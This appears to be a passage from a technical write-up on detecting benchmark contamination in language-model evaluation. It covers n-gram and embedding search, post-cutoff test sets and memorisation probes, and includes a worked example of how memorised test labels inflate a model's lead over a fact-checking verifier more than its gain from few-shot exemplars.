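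Searching for shared runs of words finds copies but misses paraphrases. Jiang and colleagues print two versions of one Hover claim. The first says that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006, in a NASCAR series. The second says the same but refers to Carpentier as the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season. The longest run they share is six words, "in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series". A search for 13-word runs would miss the match, and a search for six-word runs would also flag every other claim that contains that phrase.

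Embedding search handles paraphrases better. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For every test item, software finds the training items with the closest embeddings, and a person reads the closest pairs to check whether the answer leaked. Closeness alone doesn't show this, because a claim and a copy with one date changed have almost the same embedding but may need opposite labels. The search can also miss a single copied paragraph if a document of several pages has only one embedding, so it is safer to embed claims and paragraphs separately.

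Neither search works on pretraining data that a company keeps private. The usual substitute is to test a model only on items published after its training data ends. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) compared GPT-3 models and several open models on datasets released before and after the models' training data was collected. The models did better on the older datasets. On classification tasks that couldn't have leaked, they rarely beat always guessing the most common label by a statistically significant margin, with or without examples in the prompt.

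That last finding no longer describes frontier models. *ToolHACE* dates from 2026, so GPT-4o, a model from 2024, can't have memorised its labels. A detector that always guessed "correct", the most common label, would score zero at marking errors, whereas GPT-4o scored 65.8 without examples.

A benchmark's date can be misleading, however, because new benchmarks often reuse old material. ClearFacts appeared in 2025 but contains claims from Hover and SciFact, which date from 2020. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the original dialogues behind *ToolHACE*, though not the errors edited into them. A company may also continue training a model on data from after the announced cut-off date.

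Researchers can also test for memorisation directly, for instance by giving the model the first half of a test item and asking for the rest. An exact continuation is strong evidence that the item was in the training data, but a failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, since the model may have memorised the label without being able to reproduce the text.

Newly written test items avoid most of these problems if new people write them from new documents. They are expensive, and they stay new only until someone publishes them. A sensible compromise is to write two or three hundred and check whether the gap between the frontier model and the verifier is about the same as on the public benchmark. New items may be harder or easier than the public ones, so a lower score for one model isn't by itself evidence of a leak. A much larger drop for one system than for the other would be more suspicious.

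### Why the gain from exemplars is safer than the lead

Test data leaked into pretraining affects comparisons between two models more than comparisons between two prompts for the same model. Suppose a frontier model has memorised the labels of 10% of the test items and gets them right with any prompt, while the verifier has memorised none.

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, zero-shot | 80 | 82 |
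| Frontier model, few-shot | 85 | 86.5 |
| Verifier | 84 | 84 |
| Gain from exemplars | 5 | 4.5 |
| Few-shot lead over the verifier | 1 | 2.5 |

Memorised items raise both of the frontier model's scores, so they have little effect on the gain, which is the difference between them. If $m$ is the share of memorised items, the measured gain is $1-m$ times the true gain. Memorisation therefore makes exemplars look slightly less useful than they are, but it more than doubles the model's measured lead over the verifier.

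By this reasoning, GPT-4o's four-point gain on ClearFacts is more trustworthy than its six-point lead over MiniCheck. Pretraining leaks might have widened that lead but probably didn't create it. If GPT-4o were no better than MiniCheck on items it hadn't memorised, it would need to have memorised about a third of the labels to score 87.3, treating macro F1 as accuracy. But its zero-shot score on the original labels was only about 70. With a third of those labels memorised, it would have been right on just 56% of the remaining items, which is barely better than guessing and hard to believe of GPT-4o.

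The argument about gains assumes that the model recalls the same items with both prompts. Exemplars with the wording and layout of a public benchmark can break this assumption by helping the model recall other items from it. If they raised the share of recalled items from 5% to 10% while the model stayed 80% accurate on the rest, its score would rise from 81% to 82% with no improvement in judgement. The exemplars used by Seo and colleagues are unlikely to have this effect, since they come from outside the test datasets and have their own reasoning format. Exemplars from a benchmark's public training split are riskier.

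The assumption also fails if the exemplars contain test items or close paraphrases of them, since this raises only the few-shot score. Nor does the assumption help when comparing gains across models. A model that has memorised more of the test has less room to improve, so its smaller gain may not mean that it learns less from examples.
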